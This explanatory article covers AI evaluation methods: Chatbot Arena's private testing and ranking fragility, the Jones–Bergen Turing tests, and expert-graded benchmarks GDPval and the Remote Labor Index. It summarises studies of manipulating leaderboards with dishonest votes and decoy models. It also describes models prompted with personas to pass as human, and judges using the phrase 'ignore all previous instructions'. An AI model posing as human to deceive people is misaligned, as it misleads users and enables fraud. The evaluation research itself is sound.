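The site had also stopped using most of the older models in battles. It had dropped 205 of the 243 public models without an announcement, while the official list of retired models included only 47. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source.

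Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its rivals. This gives them a stake in the findings, but it doesn't account for the counts the paper reports.

### What a company gains by picking the best of 27

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest score. The scores differ only because of random error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the variant's true score.

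If a variant gets n votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, its share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points. With 1,000 votes each, that is 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 variants would appear about 22 points too strong. The leaders may be only a few points apart, so an error of this size can change which model ranks first.

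New votes reduce this error because they aren't affected by the luck that led the company to choose the variant. If the variant gets another 3,000 votes after release and the site pools them with the first 1,000, the expected exaggeration drops from 22 points to between 5 and 6.

Real variants are rarely equally good, however. If some please Arena's voters more than others, the company will tend to pick one of those, and new votes will not remove that part of its lead. Arena regards this as a benefit because the site has helped a company find its best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting, in which companies learn to please Arena's voters without making a better model in general. Settling the disagreement would take evidence from outside the site on whether the chosen variant is also better at other things.

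### What Arena disputes and what it changed

In its published reply, Arena estimates that pre-release testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, or 12 if a third of the votes are ties, so Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. Arena also objects, with good reason, to a figure of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation whose spread the critics chose. For luck to add 100 points to the best of 27 equal variants, each would have to be judged on only about 50 votes. A gain that large would require variants that really differ in their appeal to voters.

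The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which Cohere submitted the same model twice. The scores were 1,069 and 1,054, and Arena replies that their margins of error, roughly 20 to 27 points, overlap. This overlap answers the charge that the site treats identical models differently, but a company exploits the same random variation when it submits many variants and keeps the highest score.

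One dispute is about the definition of "open". Arena objected to a claim that open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard and put the figure at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues now report that fully open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and open-weight models for 29.7%. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena responds to the charge of an "unstated policy" by pointing out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The rules LMSYS (2024) published that month did allow providers to withdraw a model during testing, and LMSYS promised to give them their results privately, along with up to 20% of the votes. But Arena also promises in its reply to state explicitly that a provider may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording did not make this clear. Arena says every provider has the same right to test several variants, and that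 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Even so, this right favours companies that can afford to build dozens of variants.

Arena is right that the ArenaHard experiment doesn't measure a gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment shows that Arena data can help on closely related prompts, but not how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard.

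Unequal sampling is still disputed. Arena acknowledges that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, and says in its policy that reweighting the votes keeps the scores unbiased. But University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of ranking methods in which Bradley–Terry was accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when they were spread unevenly. Even if reweighting removes the bias, a model with few votes still has a less certain score, and its maker gets less data.

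Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. It publishes a list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has labeled scores "preliminary" for models it first tested in private, until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and set a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Under the April 2026 policy, providers can still withdraw unreleased models, and the only limit on variants is what the system can handle.

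In its first response to the paper, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison called the response disappointing. Arena's rule stops a company from advertising one variant's score while selling another, but the company can still release whichever variant scored highest.

### Why it matters which other models take part

Retiring a model can change the order of those that remain. Suppose six of ten voters rank three models A, B, C, and the other four rank them B, C, A. If the site compares each pair equally often, A gets six wins against B and six against C, while B gets four against A and ten against C. The Bradley–Terry model therefore puts B first, with 14 wins to A's 12, although most voters prefer A to B. If the site retires C, A moves into first place.

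Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this to a connection with the Borda count, an election method that scores candidates by how many others each voter ranks below them. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that removing influential models from real data could reorder much of the ranking. Two sites with the same voters could therefore rank A and B in a different order because they include different rivals.

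### How a few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that deleting as few as 0.003% of the votes in Chatbot Arena's data, or three in every 100,000, could put a different model first.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the leader's advantage over a close rival. It deletes the votes that help the leader most, refits the Bradley–Terry model and checks whether the order has changed. Every reversal found this way is therefore real, but the method may miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

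This is a worst-case test. If one candidate wins an election by three votes, removing four well-chosen ballots changes the winner, but losing four ballots at random almost certainly doesn't. Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared targeted changes with random ones and found that up to 30 random changes barely moved the overall ranking. Huang and colleagues' result therefore means that the evidence for the leader over the runner-up can be extremely thin, not that Arena's order would change if the site lost a little data at random.

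Oyarhoseini and colleagues then looked for the fewest comparisons they had to remove, or reverse, to change first place in several sets of data:

| Data | Comparisons | Removals needed | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, public votes | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 6 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
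| WebDev Arena, building web pages | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |
| Basketball, 50 NBA teams | 109,892 | 24 (0.02%) | 15 (0.01%) |

MT-bench, in which experts compared answers to prepared questions, was much steadier than Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because it used expert judges and carefully written prompts. Experts may notice errors that casual voters miss, and good prompts make differences in quality easier to see. Both would make judgements more consistent and the winner clearer.

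But Huang and colleagues also found that sensitivity depends on how far apart the models' scores are, so a large gap at the top could keep a ranking stable regardless of who the judges were. The other rows suggest that expertise is only part of the explanation. WebDev Arena relies on public votes, yet changing its leader required removing 1.70% of them. Rankings based on basketball results, which don't depend on anyone's taste, were almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's.

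The ranking at first place or another chosen boundary is much harder to change under a stricter rule. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also counted the changes needed to put the lower-ranked model clearly ahead, with its whole confidence interval above its rival's. On average, this took 13 times as many changes as making the two models swap places, which is easy when they are nearly equal.

### Deliberate manipulation

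People can manipulate the rankings deliberately. In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues reported that their method could move a chosen model up or down with fewer changed votes than earlier techniques. In November, Fleisig and colleagues measured the effect of dishonest votes, slanted choices of prompts, and extra models entered only to influence the ranking. Using more than 100,000 past votes on 55 models, they found that a single method could raise a model by 15 to 20 places, and a combination could raise it by up to 45.

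The largest effects took many added votes. The researchers allowed up to 10,000, about a tenth of the data. Adding votes equal to less than 2% of the data was enough to move some models two or three places. Models near the top were harder to move, partly because they had taken part in more battles. These were simulations on old data, so they show how vulnerable the ranking method is. They don't show that anyone has manipulated Arena this way or that its current filters would miss it.

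Fleisig and colleagues propose a safeguard against each method and argue that even an honestly run leaderboard remains vulnerable as long as it combines the Bradley–Terry model with open voting, prompting or entry. Arena already addresses part of the problem by removing suspicious voters and answers that reveal a model's name. Its staff could also use Huang and colleagues' test to find the votes on which a ranking depends most, and inspect them before announcing a new leader. Singh and colleagues want a limit on private variants for fairness, which would also make it harder to crowd Arena with extra entries.

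### Preference, ability or taste

A vote records that one person preferred one answer to another. That may be all there is to measure when the request is for a birthday message, but the preferred answer to a medical or coding question may be wrong, and the site doesn't require voters to check. Votes partly reflect ability, since people tend to dislike answers they can see are bad, but they reflect it less when mistakes are hard to spot.

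Arena has tried to measure ability more directly by ranking models on separate groups of prompts. In November 2025 it introduced a leaderboard for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and others for groups of occupations. Harder questions can widen the gaps between models' scores. But the voters may not be experts, because Arena selects the prompts by their depth and precision, not by the qualifications of the person who wrote them.

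Voters are also self-selected. Arena describes its users as a mixture of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and ordinary members of the public, and the most active can cast many more votes than the rest. In February 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 5 million votes and 60 million conversations a month, so most conversations evidently never lead to a vote that counts. The ranking therefore reflects the preferences of people who visit the site and choose to vote, on the things they happen to ask.

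More votes do not solve this problem. Suppose 60% of people under 35 prefer model A, while 60% of older people prefer model B. If 80% of the voters are under 35, A gets 56% of the votes. In a population where only 30% are under 35, A would get 46%.

New products can spread the same bias. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEvals, which, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, ranks models with reward models based on millions of its users' preferences. A reward model is an AI system that predicts which answer people will prefer, so if it learns from an unusual crowd, it will predict that crowd's preferences.

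Another approach is to recruit the raters, as Prolific, a company that finds paid participants for research, does for its HUMAINE leaderboard. It recruits people in the United States and Britain across demographic groups, asks them to talk with two models and compare them, and weights the results to match census figures. In the example above, weighting would count each older voter more heavily until the two age groups had their correct shares, and B would win.

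Weighting can correct only for characteristics that researchers record. A panel may match the population in age and still differ from it in patience or interest in AI, and people paid to hold a conversation may care less about the answer than someone who needs it. The right group of raters also depends on the decision their ratings will inform. A public broadcaster might want the views of the whole country, while a software company would learn more from programmers.

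### What a second crowd would probably confirm

If another team built its own site and recruited new voters, it would be more likely to find the same order when the gaps between models were large. For example, if two models' scores each have a standard error of 5 points and the true lead is 2 points, a second team with the same kind of voters would find the true leader ahead about 61% of the time. With a true lead of 20 points, that would rise to more than 99%.

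A different kind of crowd also has different tastes, which Arena's confidence intervals don't account for. Suppose this difference typically moves the gap between two models by 15 points in either direction. The second team would then agree about the 2-point lead only 55% of the time and about the 20-point lead 89% of the time, but it would almost never reverse a 100-point lead. Broad tiers should therefore stay much the same unless the new crowd judges chatbots by very different standards. When the leading models are only a few points apart, the second crowd could easily rank a different one first.

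## Human judges in a controlled experiment: the Turing test

Arena's voters volunteer, ask what they like and vote as often as they please. In a Turing test, an experimenter recruits the judges and has each of them talk by text with a person and a machine, then say which is the person. The experimenter must also choose who judges, how long they talk and what counts as a pass, because Turing left most of this open.

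### Turing's proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing describes a parlour game in which an interrogator in another room sends typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?"

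The standard therefore compares two error rates. If men fool the interrogator in 40% of games, a machine must do so in about 40% too. Turing did not say how many games this would take, how long each should last, or how much the interrogator should know about machines. He also changed the other player from a woman to a man later in the article.

Turing also believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Many people treat this figure as the pass mark, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that it was a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. A machine that passes for the human in 35% of games would beat the prediction but fall well short of the 50% pass mark that experimenters now tend to use.

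### How Jones and Bergen filled the gaps

The best-known modern version of the Turing test comes from two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. They reported the first results in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The peer-reviewed account, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment.

The first judges were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21. The second group was 158 people recruited through Prolific, with an average age of 39. The students received course credit, and the Prolific group received money.

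In each game, a judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and the other to an AI system. The judge knew that exactly one was human, and sent the first message in both windows. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the AI's replies arrived after a delay that depended on their length, so that their speed would not reveal which was the AI. After five minutes at most, the judge had to pick the human, rate their confidence and give a reason. Each participant played four games as the judge and four as the human witness, with no feedback in between. A typical conversation had eight messages.

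The test is harder for the machine when the judge talks to it and a person at the same time. In the team's earlier two-party experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to a single partner, and GPT-4 passed for human 54% of the time. But Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older language models in which judges spotted the machine more than 90% of the time. A judge with one partner can compare that partner only with a mental picture of a person, and may call nearly everyone human. In the three-party test, a judge who guesses which partner is human is right half the time, so 50% is a natural benchmark.

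The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, each with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and included the players' instructions and recent news. The persona prompt added a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested ELIZA, a 1960s program that builds replies by matching and substituting keywords, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o with the basic prompt.

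The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the AI as the human, with the number of games in brackets:

| AI witness | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% (107) | 75.5% (147) |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45.4% (108) | 64.7% (139) |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26.4% (53) | 47.1% (70) |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 27.7% (65) | 42.1% (76) |
| ELIZA | 18.3% (60) | 27.4% (73) |
| GPT-4o, basic | 16.7% (54) | 25.4% (71) |

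That makes 1,023 games and 2,046 conversations. Across both groups, judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person 73% of the time, Llama with the persona 56%, and ELIZA 23%. Judges who guessed at random would have chosen ELIZA about half the time, so its low rate is evidence that most judges could tell a person from a weak program.

### When a small study makes passing easy

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. This makes it easier to pass in a small study, where only a large difference from 50% is statistically significant. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 50 of its 141 games (35%), which is clearly below chance. Wellyanto and colleagues asked 20 people to distinguish one of the researchers, whom they knew, from a language model imitating that researcher. The model won seven of the 20 rounds, also 35%, but that is too few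 rounds to rule out guessing. The model would therefore have passed under Jones and Bergen's rule, although Wellyanto and colleagues treat the result as no more than suggestive.

The main result for GPT-4.5 avoids this problem, because both groups picked it significantly more often than the human. But it raises another, because a machine judged to be the human 73% of the time isn't strictly indistinguishable from a person. Reversing the judges' verdicts would identify it correctly in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so if both were real people, one might also win most of the games.

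### The persona prompt decides the result

Against students, GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games with the persona and 28% without it. With the basic prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. A team that tested only the basic prompt on students would have reported that GPT-4.5 fails the Turing test.

Jones and Bergen chose the persona after a pilot study of five prompts and seven language models, in which this prompt and these two models did best. The reported games were new, so lucky results in the pilot don't inflate the win rates. But the win rates reflect what the models can do with the best instructions the researchers found, and a better prompt might raise them further.

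Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't undermine a pass, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. This is a good argument that the model can pass for a person, but a weaker one that it can work out how to, because people had to supply the character. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen makes a similar distinction between appearing human and working out what that would take.

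The human witnesses received no such instructions. Jones and Bergen wonder whether these witnesses would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. A fuller comparison would give some of the witnesses the persona prompt.

### What the second group confirmed

The Prolific experiment was a planned replication. Both groups produced the same ranking except for the two models with the basic prompt, which had similar scores and swapped places. In both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona beat the human witnesses, and ELIZA and GPT-4o came last.

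Students identified the human more often than Prolific participants did against all six systems, by 6 to 21 percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as campus lunch spots and current slang, although the two groups also differed in age and in how they were paid. The systems' lower scores with students changed some conclusions. Llama with the persona won significantly more than half its games on Prolific, but not against students. With the basic prompt, both models passed on Prolific but failed with students.

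The same researchers ran both experiments with the same interface, so the matching results show only that the main finding holds for a different set of judges. Another laboratory might get a different result if it chose a different persona or recruited more suspicious people.

Jones and Bergen then tested whether five minutes was too short. They recruited 205 more people through Prolific for 396 games, each lasting a full 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so nobody can check its original 73% by running the same model through OpenAI's service. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona instead. It won 59% of its games, a result at the edge of statistical significance, while Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models passed again.

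Other formats have given different results. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), a small study, people and AI agents held group discussions and then tried to identify the humans. The people were right 72% of the time, but this figure can't be compared directly with a 50% benchmark because accuracy in a group depends on the mix of humans and machines. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read online discussions instead of joining in. Their accuracy rose with discussion length at first but fell to near chance at 16 posts, possibly because readers lost focus.

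### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much stricter test dates from 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to charity. Their rules, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), set up a committee with one member for each side and a neutral third member. The committee chooses three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know. The rules allow expert judges but don't require them.

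Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all. Everyone may invent a life story. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils.

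Suppose the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 3, for a median of 3. If the foils' medians are 4, 3 and 1, the computer ties with one and beats another, so it meets the second condition.

Two hours give a judge time to return to earlier answers, catch contradictions and see whether a character stays consistent. Three judges are a very small sample, though. If a computer has a 30% chance of fooling each judge independently, it will fool at least two of them about 22% of the time. The ranking condition makes a lucky pass less likely, and the rules require at least three trials in each session, but they don't specify how many of these the computer must pass. The bet's format tests a system in much more depth than Jones and Bergen's experiment did, but with far less statistical precision. Their 15-minute result is weak evidence about what would happen after two hours.

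Kurzweil expects a long period of dubious claims before a program really passes. In 2014 he rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old writing in his second language. Here too, the persona helped decide the result, because it gave judges an excuse for the chatbot's mistakes. Forecasters answering Barnett's Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

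### Imitation or intelligence?

Critics have long objected that the test rewards imitation and depends on gullible judges. Jones and Bergen's data support part of this objection. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they mentioned style of language most often. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a respondent was human.

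Judges took GPT-4o and ELIZA for human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can write programs and answer questions on most subjects, while ELIZA rearranges keywords. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Because the test didn't separate the two systems, it has poor convergent validity as a measure of intelligence.

Turing expected machines to hide their strengths. In one of his sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. He accepted that a machine might think quite unlike a person and so fail the game, but he replied that this objection need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. Passing would still count for something, even though failing would prove little.

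Turing also suggested countering the charge of mere parroting by asking more questions. In his example, an examiner questions the machine about a sonnet, asking why "a spring day" wouldn't do as well as "a summer's day" and following up each reply. Good answers to such questions are much harder to dismiss as a trick. But this defence works only if judges question the machine in this way, and few of Jones and Bergen's judges did.

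Jones and Bergen add that superficial tricks can't fully explain a machine's success, because it must seem more human than the real person in the other window. That is harder than seeming plausible, but a machine can still do it with slang and typing errors if the judge decides by them. The evidence better supports their more modest interpretation that the test measures how closely a system matches people's idea of a human. This is still worth knowing, because a system that passes could stand in for a person in a fraud.

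Direct evidence also supports the charge that judges lack skill. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's transcripts to automated judges. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, identified the human in 89% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, compared with 55% for the original human judges. The conversations therefore contained clues that people missed. The best detectors may have had an advantage, because they came out after the models they were judging and could have been trained on those models' output. The detectors were also unreliable in some cases. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% when the AI had a persona, and GPTZero was right about ELIZA only 59% of the time.

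### Judges change too

A machine can pass because its writing contains no clues to its source or because the judge misses them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*, with more than 3,800 people. Each judge read pairs of answers to questions about short stories, with one answer written by a person and the other by a GPT model. A statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source with 98% accuracy for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were somewhat more human-like but still contained plenty of clues.

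People's performance fell much further. On a scale where zero means no ability to tell the two apart, their score for spotting the AI's answer dropped from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. Their score for spotting the human's answer dropped from 1.10 to 0.27.

Experience with chatbots may help judges, but the evidence is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' GPT-5 experiment, frequent chatbot users were better at spotting the AI's answer but no better at spotting the human's. With GPT-4, chatbot use made no consistent difference, and Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect either. These results all compare different people at one time, so they can't show how the same judges change as they get used to AI. Frequent users may also differ from other people in many other ways.

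There are still good reasons to expect change. Judges rely on beliefs about what machines are like, and those beliefs quickly go out of date. Someone who thinks AI is always polite will take a rude chatbot for a person until they have come across a few. Judges can also learn tactics. In Jones and Bergen's games, the most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", although they may have been more skilful to begin with. If these tactics become widely known, more judges will use them and developers will prepare their models for them.

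A team that repeats the five-minute protocol in 2030 will therefore be running a different test, even with the same interface and instructions. If the team also uses a newer model, it won't know whether a change in win rate comes from the model or the judges. It can find out by also testing an old system. Anyone can still run ELIZA, and Llama's trained parameters are available to download, so new judges can face the same opponents.

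Llama and ELIZA both did worse in the 15-minute experiment than in the first Prolific run, with Llama falling from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Longer conversations, warier judges or chance could explain the drops. Repeating the five-minute games with Llama, ELIZA and enough new judges would show whether the extra time was responsible.

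## Blind grading by professionals: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give every AI system the same fixed set of jobs, as a static benchmark does, but replace the answer key with expert judgement. Graders compare the system's finished work with a professional's version of the same job. OpenAI, which built GDPval, makes the grading blind by hiding which version a person made. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which built the Remote Labor Index, do not hide this.

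Both teams published papers in October 2025. The best model matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons on GDPval, but the best system completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

### Who writes GDPval's tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. It includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in each sector, such as software developers and audio technicians.

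People who do these jobs based the tasks on their own work. They had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. For each task, they supplied a request, any files it required, and a finished piece of work. Other experts then reviewed the task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a "gold subset" of 220, whose requests and files anyone can download. Each task in the subset takes a professional almost seven hours on average.

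### One task from brief to verdict

In one task, a touring band's sound technician has to draw a stage plot, a plan that shows venues where everything goes on stage. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces the brief. A comparison would go as follows.

1. The model reads what each of the five musicians plays and needs to hear. It has to produce a one-page PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.
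2. A grader from the same occupation opens the brief and two unlabelled PDFs, one by the model and one by the task's author.
3. The grader checks the details. The bass player stands stage right, which means the performers' right as they face the audience, so the bass amplifier belongs on the left of the page. Someone outside the trade could easily miss a mistake here. Other points, such as whether a hurried stage crew could read the plan, are a matter of judgement.
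4. The grader picks the better plan or declares a tie, and writes down the reasons. A first review of a task takes 109 minutes on average.

OpenAI collected three versions of each task from each model and three verdicts on each version, or 1,980 verdicts per model. Suppose one technician prefers the model's stage plot, another prefers the author's and a third calls it a tie. The headline score counts wins and ties together, so the model gets 67%. If a tie counted as half a win, it would get 50%.

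Counting ties with wins also puts parity above 50%. If two equally good professionals tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the comparisons and score 60% on wins plus ties, so a model that scored 50% against a professional would still be behind.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, 47.6%. In the paper's cost analysis, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% and GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5%. These human-graded results cover models from 2025 and earlier, which newer models have long since replaced.

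### What 71% agreement means for close scores

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues give a win 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and calculate

agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

The three technicians above would have an average agreement of 33%. Across the gold subset, two experts agreed 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time.

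An automated grader could agree with a single expert more often than the 71% of the time that experts agree with each other. If experts judge independently, like the raters in the opening section's example, 71% agreement could mean that each gives the prevailing verdict 82% of the time. A grader that always gave that verdict would then agree with a single expert 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, the automated grader's 66% agreement means it gives the prevailing verdict about 75% of the time. That is about seven points below the experts' rate, a wider gap than the five points between the agreement rates.

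Disagreement also makes models look more alike. If 18% of verdicts go against the prevailing view at random, models that should score 50% and 60% will score 50% and 56%. The errors can't be completely random, however, because then no model could score below 18%, and GPT-4o did. Experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and least about strong models, whose scores are closest. When OpenAI showed other experts work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

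The margin of error depends on how independent the nine verdicts on each task are. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the 95% interval around Opus 4.1's score would be about 2 points either way. If nine verdicts on a task gave no more information than one, it would be nearly 7 points. A second panel would probably confirm a lead of almost 9 points, like Opus 4.1's over GPT-5, but a lead of 2 or 3 points could easily disappear.

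### Real freelance projects and a reasonable client

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, for $41 each on average. The index has 240 projects after filtering, including some from other sources. Each comes with a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The original work took the professionals 28.9 hours per project on average, with a median of 11.5, and cost $143,991 in total.

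Graders decide whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. They must excuse minor flaws in the AI's work if the professional's version has similar ones. They spend about 11 minutes on each comparison and stop as soon as they find a fatal fault. The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. The automation rate is the share of projects on which at least two of the three graders accept the AI's work.

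The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes several projects and their results. In one, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The freelancer has to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier systems had, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude and rounded. A client wouldn't accept it as finished work, so it adds no more to the automation rate than a corrupted file would.

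Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the work was bad enough to reject, so this figure can't be compared directly with GDPval's 71%. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree 94% of the time. When graders compared two AI systems' work and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance.

The team therefore also reviewed every acceptance by hand, and two authors regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found no wrongful rejections. Reviewing every acceptance protects well against inflated scores. The regrading is a weaker check, because finding no errors in 50 projects is still compatible with wrongful rejections in up to 5.8% of all projects, more than twice the best score at the time.

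### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus, an AI agent, was the first leader, completing six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. GPT-5 completed 1.7%. In the latest results, from July 2026, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Import AI (2026) gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, when graders had finished only 218 of its 240 projects, according to The Decoder.

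The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but with 240 projects, Fable 5's 95% interval would run from about 11% to 20%, so its lead over Opus 4.8 is fairly secure. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are five projects apart, and a new set of projects could reverse their order.

The Center for AI Safety also improved the harness, so better models explain only part of the rise. The new systems had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised each draft until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. The new score is a better estimate of what the systems can do, but we can't tell from it how much of the increase came from the models themselves.

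### Automated graders as stand-ins

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's review costs $86, so 1,980 verdicts on a single model would cost about $170,000. An automated grader is much cheaper, but OpenAI's grader agreed less well with experts on work by strong OpenAI models. This may be a sign of bias, since language models often rate their own output more highly. OpenAI also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably. For example, it has no internet access and handles sounds other than speech poorly.

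The Remote Labor Index team tested whether an automated judge would remain accurate as models improved. They adjusted its pass mark on four older systems until it accepted about 3% of their work, close to the human graders' 3.3%. They then gave it work from two new models:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but overstated the new models' success by a factor of two to three. GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom design suggests why. Its picture of the finished room looked good, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to inspect the 3D file to notice this, and current AI systems are poor at operating 3D software. As models get better at making work that looks finished,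 a judge that relies on appearances will overstate their progress.

GDPval-AA replaces GDPval's experts with AI judges altogether. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it on the 220 public tasks. It differs from OpenAI's original in several ways:

| | GDPval | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Professionals in the occupation | A panel of AI models |
| Competing work | A human expert's | Another model's |
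| Attempts per task | Three | One |
| Software | Different tools for different companies' models | The same harness for every model |
| Score | Share of wins and ties | Elo rating |

On 26 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPval-AA with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Their margins of error are 25 to 27 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. Even if Opus 5.5's 9-point lead is real, its expected score against Muse Wonder Full is only 51%.

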